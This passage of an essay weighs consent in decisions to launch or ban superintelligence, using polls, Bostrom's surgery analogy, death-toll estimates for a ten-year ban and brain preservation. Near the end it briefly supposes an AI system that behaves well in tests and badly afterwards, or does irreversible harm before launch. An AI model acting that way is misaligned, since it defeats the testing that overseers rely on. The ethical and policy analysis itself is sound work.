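| Roy Morgan | 3,543 Australian adults | 2–4 October 2025 | 25% saw a risk of extinction from AI within 20 years |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI |
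| The Argument | 3,008 US registered voters | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 27% thought extinction from AI likely |

None of these questions asked people what risk they would accept. Someone might think extinction unlikely and still refuse a 1% chance of it, while a dying person might want to go ahead despite thinking it likely. The polls measure beliefs about the danger, which are necessary for consent but not sufficient.

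Polls also suggest many people have not thought about the subject for long. In the poll by The Argument, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause extinction but still left it out of their top two. The magazine's staff warned that opinion could change quickly if the danger began to seem real.

A majority in favour of a launch one year might be gone by the next, because opinion about AI in general is already changing. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30 it rose from 36% to 47%, so the young may not remain AI's strongest supporters.

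### How many people want much longer lives

The argument that superintelligence would benefit people who refuse it assumes that they want what it offers. Many people do not want a very long life, even without risk. For *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. 56% said no and 38% said yes, although 68% thought that most other people would want the treatments.

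Some people who said no may have pictured forty years in a nursing home, and they might answer differently if the treatments kept them young. The poll is also more than a decade old. Still, the poll is a good reason not to follow the calculations of shared benefit in counting every extra year as a benefit to everyone.

Cures for disease are much more popular than an end to ageing. Bryson Gillette found that 83% of Americans considered curing diseases a good reason to build "expert-level" AI, which it described as matching skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Only 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 22% considered it a bad one. The two questions were about different kinds of AI, so the gap may partly reflect fear of the more powerful systems. But many people do seem to want their illnesses cured without wanting old age abolished.

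In the same poll, 66% thought possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Together with the 58%, this means at least 24% of respondents accepted both reasons. The poll does not show which reason mattered more to them, and someone would need to know that before treating their answers as consent to the gamble.

### Cures against extinction

The 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence is the survey that comes closest to asking about this trade directly. University of Queensland researchers questioned 933 Australians for it and compiled their technical report on 26 November 2025, according to the university's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

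Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of survey respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. Taken literally, this standard is very strict, since an extinction risk of one in 55 million a year would also cause 150 deaths a year on average. But respondents give up nothing by asking for the highest standard, so the survey does not show that all of the 94% would refuse a gamble that might cure them.

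Another question did involve a trade-off with safety. Noetel writes that half of respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Even if the catastrophe killed everyone, accepting would have raised a person's expected remaining years from 40 to 59.4, or from 60 to 79.2, a gain of about 19 years in either case.

They may not have believed in the benefits, or may have cared more about the survival of their families and of humanity than about extra years of life. They may also have given great weight to the worst case, which Buchak thinks can be reasonable. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. The survey question also differs from the one that people willing to gamble on superintelligence would ask. A catastrophe need not mean extinction, 20 years is much less than the centuries that Bostrom considers,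 and some respondents may have been thinking mainly about the climate.

The same survey found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a fifty-year delay. In Bostrom's timing model, someone with 40 years left has about a 22% chance of dying during a ten-year delay. If she cared only about her own life expectancy, she should not accept that chance of dying to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points. But Noetel's summary of this question doesn't mention cures, so respondents may not have realised that a delay could harm them.

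Informal internet polls have presented the trade-off more bluntly, for instance by offering a 90% chance that all diseases are cured and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Respondents choose to take part, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. A proper survey would ask a representative sample in many countries about extinction specifically, vary both the risk and the number of extra years, and offer a slower, safer route to the same cures. It should include enough seriously ill people to find out what they want, since both sides of the argument speak for them.

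Even a perfect survey would not be a vote, because respondents know that their answers have no consequences, but it could still test claims about what the public would accept. Häggström guessed that most people would dismiss even a 1% risk as absurd, and the Australian result suggests that roughly half would. It also suggests that Australia does not yet have the solid majority he asks for at a 1% risk, which is a tenth of the lowest risk in Hinton's range.

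## Whether a ban imposes death on people who never agreed to it

People willing to gamble on AI can also use the argument from consent against a ban. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age, and no government has asked the dying whether it should forbid a technology that might save them. A launch would risk the lives of people who refuse the risk, but a ban would leave people who wanted the cure to die without having agreed to the ban.

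The best argument from people willing to accept AI's risks is that a ban imposes death on people who never agreed to it, and this argument has prominent supporters. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends faster development largely because he expects it to bring medical progress and prosperity to billions of people alive today. The investor Marc Andreessen has gone further, calling the prevention of AI that would have saved lives a form of murder.

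### The patient and the surgeon

Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because most people who have ever lived are already dead and the rest of us will die within decades.

Bostrom therefore rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A roulette player would be safe if he put the gun down, but nobody is safe from ageing. He instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering a bypass. Without the operation she might live for several more months, but her small daily risk of death adds up. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. The best time to operate depends partly on how fast her heart is failing and whether a more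 skilful surgeon will soon be available.

The analogy is right on one important point, that declining the gamble is dangerous too. Anyone who calls a ban the safe option overlooks the people who will die while it lasts. Bostrom adds that superintelligence might protect people from wars and engineered diseases, so a world without it would still face those dangers.

The analogy is less helpful about who decides. A commenter on the paper objected that it leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a planner choose the date of her operation. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that someone can work out the trade-offs for her without settling who ought to choose. That is a fair defence of a paper about people's interests, but it means the analogy can't be used to answer people who refuse the risk. In a closer analogy, one surgeon would operate on 8 billion patients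 at once, some with months to live and some newborn, and the operation could kill them all.

Another commenter asked what the same reasoning would have recommended to earlier generations, who were dying too. In Bostrom's simplest model, they should have accepted any gamble with a better than 3% chance of giving them 1,400 years of life. If several generations had taken such gambles, humanity would probably have died out long ago. When a patient dies in surgery, other people survive, which is one reason we let her take such a large risk.

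Bostrom's models count only people alive today, and he recommends no policy. Häggström calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom answer any charge of recklessness by saying he had only calculated what follows from one point of view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the promised follow-up.

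Bostrom answered other critics by saying that philosophers often work out what a position implies without endorsing it, as his own earlier papers did for a view that counts all future people. He also conceded that people might well quote the new paper misleadingly. His defence works for the models, which state their assumptions, but less well for the surgery analogy, which he presents in both the abstract and the conclusion as simply the right way to think about superintelligence.

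### Ten years of deaths against a 10% risk

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year ban. A 10% extinction risk means 820 million expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now living. If ten years of research removed the risk completely, and if success would end death from disease and ageing at once, the ban would save about 200 million lives on average. On the same assumptions, a ban would save lives on balance only if it lasted less than about 13 years, or less than 16 months if the risk were 1%.

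The ban's advantage depends on how much safer superintelligence becomes during the wait. The table adds the deaths during that time to the expected deaths when someone launches it.

| Choice | Deaths during the wait | Expected deaths from the launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now at a 10% risk | 0 | 820 million | 820 million |
| Wait ten years, launch at 5% | 620 million | 380 million | 1 billion |
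| Wait ten years, launch at 2.6% | 620 million | 200 million | 820 million |
| Wait ten years, launch at 1% | 620 million | 76 million | About 700 million |

On these figures, waiting ten years would be justified only if safety research cut the risk by about 13% every year. Halving the risk over the ten years would not be enough. A permanent ban does worst, since everyone alive today would eventually die under it.

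Other assumptions lower the estimated death toll of a ban. If companies need five more years to build superintelligence even without a ban, the first five years of a ban deprive nobody of a cure, and the toll of a ten-year ban falls to 310 million. It falls again if the cures reach only some of the people who need them. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, the toll is close to zero. He writes that delay would cause deaths if superintelligence weren't going to kill "exactly the same people".

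Counting years instead of deaths also favours waiting, at least if the cures are modest. If success adds 20 years to everyone's life, each person who dies during the ban loses those 20 years, for a total loss of about 12 billion years. Extinction would take 60 years from the average person, the 40 she already expects and the 20 she would have gained, so a 10% risk of it means an expected loss of 49 billion years. If the cures add centuries, the 40 years make little difference, and the ratio between the two losses returns to roughly four to three.

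Some assumptions favour launching. If a decade without superintelligence carried an extra 1% risk of extinction from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic, that would add 82 million to the expected death toll from waiting. The world's population is also ageing, so the daily number of deaths will probably rise.

Future generations would outweigh all of this if we counted them equally. Häggström cites Bostrom's earlier estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. A 10% chance of losing them all is more than a million times worse than 620 million deaths. But Häggström now considers this argument an impractical detour, since AI threatens people who are alive now. It is also the argument least likely to persuade a dying patient, because accepting it would mean giving up her life for people who do not yet exist.

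Häggström declined when asked for a calculation about a world with superintelligence. He thought the uncertainties were too large for a model to be very informative, and that the numbers would only make an argument look more scientific than it was. His warning applies to the totals above, which are useful for seeing which assumptions matter but do not establish that either policy would save more lives.

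### Whose deaths, and how likely

Most of the people who died during a ban would be old, whereas extinction would kill children too. Some people think this makes the deaths during a ban less bad, because a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age because today they often bring illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might remove.

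Bostrom also denies that having lived longer weakens a person's claim to treatment. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the younger one has the stronger claim just because he has lived less. If he is right, nobody can defend a ban by saying that the people who die because of it have already lived long enough. But extinction would kill the young as well as the old, so giving their deaths equal weight doesn't by itself show that a ban is wrong.

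People's chances of dying during a ban differ greatly. In Bostrom's model, a man with a remaining life expectancy of 9 years has a 67% chance of dying during a ten-year wait. At today's death rates, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1% chance of dying in that time. If launching now carries a 10% risk of death for each of them, the ban endangers the man much more than the launch endangers the 20-year-old.

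She has more years to lose, but even measured in years, his loss is at least as large as hers. Suppose again that success adds 20 years and that waiting ten years would remove the risk. Waiting then shortens his life expectancy by about 10 years, while launching now shortens hers by about 8. So the dying have a serious complaint against a ban, and supporters of a ban cannot dismiss it by pointing to the size of the risk to everyone else. They need to show that preventing his rescue is different from endangering her.

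### When a better total is not enough

Even if the totals favoured a launch, we would need a further argument to show that anyone may go ahead without consent.

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that one can read his extinction risk as the expected share of the population that dies, and Jones acknowledged something similar about his own calculation. A commenter applied this reading to Bostrom's 97% limit by imagining that someone killed 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find that monstrous, yet it is better in one respect than a 97% risk of extinction, because humanity survives.

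Bostrom replied that he had never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were the same.

His reply deals with the 97% case, but the difficulty remains when the numbers are much more favourable. A hypothetical factory could give everyone the cures ten years early and save 620 million people, but its fumes would certainly kill 100 million others, scattered at random across the world. Each person's chance of dying from the fumes would be about 1.2%, compared with an average chance of 7.6% of dying during a ten-year wait. The factory would save more than six people for each one it killed, but it would still be hard to accept that its owners could run it without asking anyone.

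Someone who cares only about the total would run the factory. This position is consistent, and it can justify a launch against the refusers' will if the launch would improve the total. But it gives no special weight to consent, so it cannot support the complaint that a ban takes away the choice of the willing. The same reasoning would justify a ban against the will of the dying if a launch would make the total worse.

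### Killing, letting die and blocking a rescue

People who oppose a launch often say that it would kill them, while a ban would only let disease take its course. Futurism's *Matrix Math* reports that Bostrom told *Wired* he was "irked" by people who say that anyone who builds AI will kill them and their children. The accusation relies on the distinction between killing and letting die, which most people accept in ordinary cases. In an example by the philosopher Philippa Foot, rescuers hurrying to save five people may drive past one person who also needs help, but they may not drive over a man trapped on the road, even though one person dies in either case.

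A company that launched a superintelligence would be like a driver who might run somebody over. If the launch went wrong, the company would have killed people unintentionally. Engineers who declined to build it would be like rescuers who stay at home, and few people would say they had killed anyone.

A government that bans superintelligence does more than let people die, because it uses force against people who are trying to help. In a discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that slowing research does not harm patients, since nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure, or an agency that refuses to fund one. A defender of faster development replied that a ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. The surgeon comparison is closer, because a ban stops everyone, while a scientist who retires leaves others free to continue.

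Still, preventing a rescue is sometimes permissible. If a lifeguard is about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers to reach a drowning man, a bystander may take the keys. A patient with liver failure could die because the law forbids a surgeon to take a liver from someone who refuses to give it, and the police would use force to stop the operation. The patient never agreed to that law, but hardly anyone thinks the state has killed her.

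These cases show why it is not enough to object that the dying never agreed to a ban. People live under many laws they never agreed to, and some die as a result. A patient's consent is necessary when a law would take away something she has a claim to, but nobody has a claim to be rescued no matter how much it harms other people. Volokh's right of medical self-defence has the same limit, since it does not allow a patient to injure people who pose no threat to her.

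She might reply that the refusers do threaten her, because they are keeping her from a cure. But they did not cause her illness, and they want to stop her only because her rescue would endanger them. If they had no such reason, she would be right. A government that banned a safe cure because it disliked long lives would be doing something close to killing the people who needed it.

A launch also differs from taking someone's liver because it would probably hurt no one. At a 10% risk, the refusers would have a 90% chance of surviving it. So the organ case shows that a state may block some rescues, but not how dangerous a rescue must be before the state may block it.

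### A way out that might bring the building down

Suppose an earthquake has trapped 20 people in a damaged block of flats. One woman is in the cellar, where the air will run out within hours. She could escape by breaking through a wall, but there is a 10% chance that the building would then collapse and kill everyone. The other 19 have plenty of air, and rescuers will reach them in two days.

If one of the others holds her back, she dies because he stopped her from saving herself. Yet he seems entitled to do it, because her escape would put him and 18 other people in serious danger. Holding her back also leads to fewer deaths, one instead of the average of two if she breaks the wall. If the chance of a collapse were one in a million, he would have no good reason to hold her back, and we would blame him for her death.

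The answer is less clear if ten of the 20 people are in the cellar. Breaking the wall still leads to two deaths on average, but holding the ten back leads to ten deaths. Many people would think that the ten are entitled to break through, or at least that the others ought to agree to it. Others would say that each person upstairs is still entitled to refuse a one-in-ten chance of death. But a ten-year ban is closer to the case of the woman alone, because about 7.6% of the world's population would die during it, which is one or two people out of 20.

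Now suppose that no rescuers are coming and that everyone's air will run out tonight. A man who refuses the risk would lose at most a few hours if the building fell, and he would keep his life if it held. He can complain that nobody asked him, but if he gets his way, everyone will die, including him. Surely the woman may break the wall, even if the chance of collapse is 50%.

Bostrom says that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence. If everyone were about to die and had no other hope, people who refused the risk of building it would have a very weak objection. But a healthy 20-year-old may have 60 years left to live. She has a great deal to lose in an AI catastrophe and plenty of time to look for a safer way to extend her life. People who live out their lives without superintelligence can also raise children, and a catastrophe would end that.

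A permanent ban would make our situation more like the one in which no rescuers are coming. If nobody could ever build superintelligence, and nothing else could slow ageing, even the young would have no other chance at a much longer life. They might still prefer an ordinary lifespan to a gamble, as many people told Pew they would, but they could no longer tell the dying that a safer option was coming.

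The woman's case is also weaker if there is another way out of the cellar, such as a narrow drain, or if the people upstairs could prop up the ceiling first. Someone who endangers others to save herself should at least have looked for a safer way.

### Medicine without superintelligence

Yudkowsky points to gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI as safer alternatives, and says that sick and dying people today very likely have a better chance of survival if humanity holds back from launching the more dangerous kind of AI. He offers little evidence for this claim, which depends heavily on his belief that a launch would kill them. If the risk of that is 10%, the alternatives would have to be very good to give a dying patient better odds than a launch would.

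There is some evidence that narrow medical AI can help. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and tested it on patients in a Phase 2a trial. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025.

AI without superhuman general abilities can already help find drugs worth testing in patients, as it did with rentosertib. But rentosertib is for one group of patients, and some of them will die before regulators decide on it. AI can speed up the search for a drug, but researchers still have to test the drug in people. Even a drug designed by superintelligence might need trials, unless the system could predict its effects in the body extremely well. The time spent on trials would reduce the number of people that launching superintelligence early could save in the first years.

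How much medicine a ban would hold back also depends on which kind of AI finds the cures. In a discussion of the online post *The Costs of Caution*, one commenter argued that promising medical systems are very different from the large language models that worry people, so caution about language models need not delay medicine. The commenter conceded that a language model might one day automate medical research. If slowing ageing requires such general scientific ability, programs that only design drugs will not fully replace it.

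Some people who fear superintelligence would spend about ten years using closely controlled general AI, at or slightly below the level of the best human experts, before anyone built something far more capable. Such systems might prevent many deaths during the wait. A ban limited to superintelligence would allow them, but the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would severely restrict them because it sets such low limits on training. How many deaths result from a ban therefore depends partly on how far below superintelligence it sets the limit.

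Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough would strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Their risk of dying during a 50-year delay would then be about the same as five years at today's death rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it, which adds up to less than ten years of ordinary risk. Most people now alive could expect to survive the wait and see a much safer launch.

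Critics complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is reasonable, because the breakthrough could greatly change his answer. He says only that it is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. He also expects that advanced AI short of superintelligence would not reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments have to pass trials and then reach patients worldwide.

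### Preserving the brain

For people who will die before any cure arrives, Yudkowsky recommends brain preservation, in which technicians use chemicals, cold or both soon after the heart stops to keep the brain from decaying. He argues that any AI able to make people immortal could almost surely restore someone from a well-preserved brain. If so, a dying patient would not need to live until superintelligence arrives. He gives the same advice to people he considers villains because they would risk everyone's life for their own immortality.

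Nobody has ever revived a preserved person. Preservation relies on the idea that memories and personality depend on the physical connections between neurons, which do not vanish the moment the heart stops. Advocates of preservation surveyed neuroscientists, whose median estimate was a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. In another survey, doctors typically gave a 25% chance that a patient preserved this way could ever be revived. These are guesses about a technology that does not exist, but so are most estimates about superintelligence.

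If we take the 25% at face value, a woman who expects to die next year would have a 25% chance of survival with preservation. She would have a 90% chance if someone could launch superintelligence this year with a 10% extinction risk and success were certain to cure her. Preservation would be the better choice for her if the extinction risk were above 75% or if superintelligence could not arrive before she died. In every case, preservation is far safer for other people.

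Many patients could not use brain preservation. Someone who dies in a car crash or alone at home may not reach a technician in time, and some people would not regard revival decades later, among strangers, as a rescue. When a reader asked Bostrom about it, he said there was a decent chance that current methods already preserve enough of the brain, but he noted that hardly anyone signs up and thought the social obstacles were formidable. A government that banned superintelligence could reasonably pay for research on preservation and offer it to the dying, but it could not count preserved patients as saved.

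### Waiting for a safer launch

The other alternative is to build superintelligence later, when it is less dangerous. Bostrom often favours some delay himself, but he would move quickly until developers have a system that is ready to launch, and then pause for some months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, because developers could study the system, test it under restrictions and use it to help with the research.

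This plan would save more of the people who are dying now than a long ban would. But the refusers would have to trust that a dangerous system will stay under control while researchers study it, and that its owners will wait. Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier because they doubt both. They have the better case if a system can do irreversible harm before anyone launches it, or can behave well in tests and badly afterwards. If tests are reliable, Bostrom's pause would add more safety for each death during the wait.

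Bostrom also worries that a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. A ban could also become permanent without procrastination if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because waiting a few more decades would suit them. By the time they are old, younger people with the same reason to wait will have replaced them.

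A ban could guard against this by stating in advance what evidence would end it and by giving old and seriously ill people a say in the reviews. Neither measure would help a patient with six months to live. Narrow medical AI will probably not cure her in time, a safer superintelligence will come too late, and brain preservation is unlikely to work. If developers could launch a superintelligence within those six months, a ban might take away her only good chance. If they could not, she would die with or without the ban, as would most of the 170,000 people who die today.
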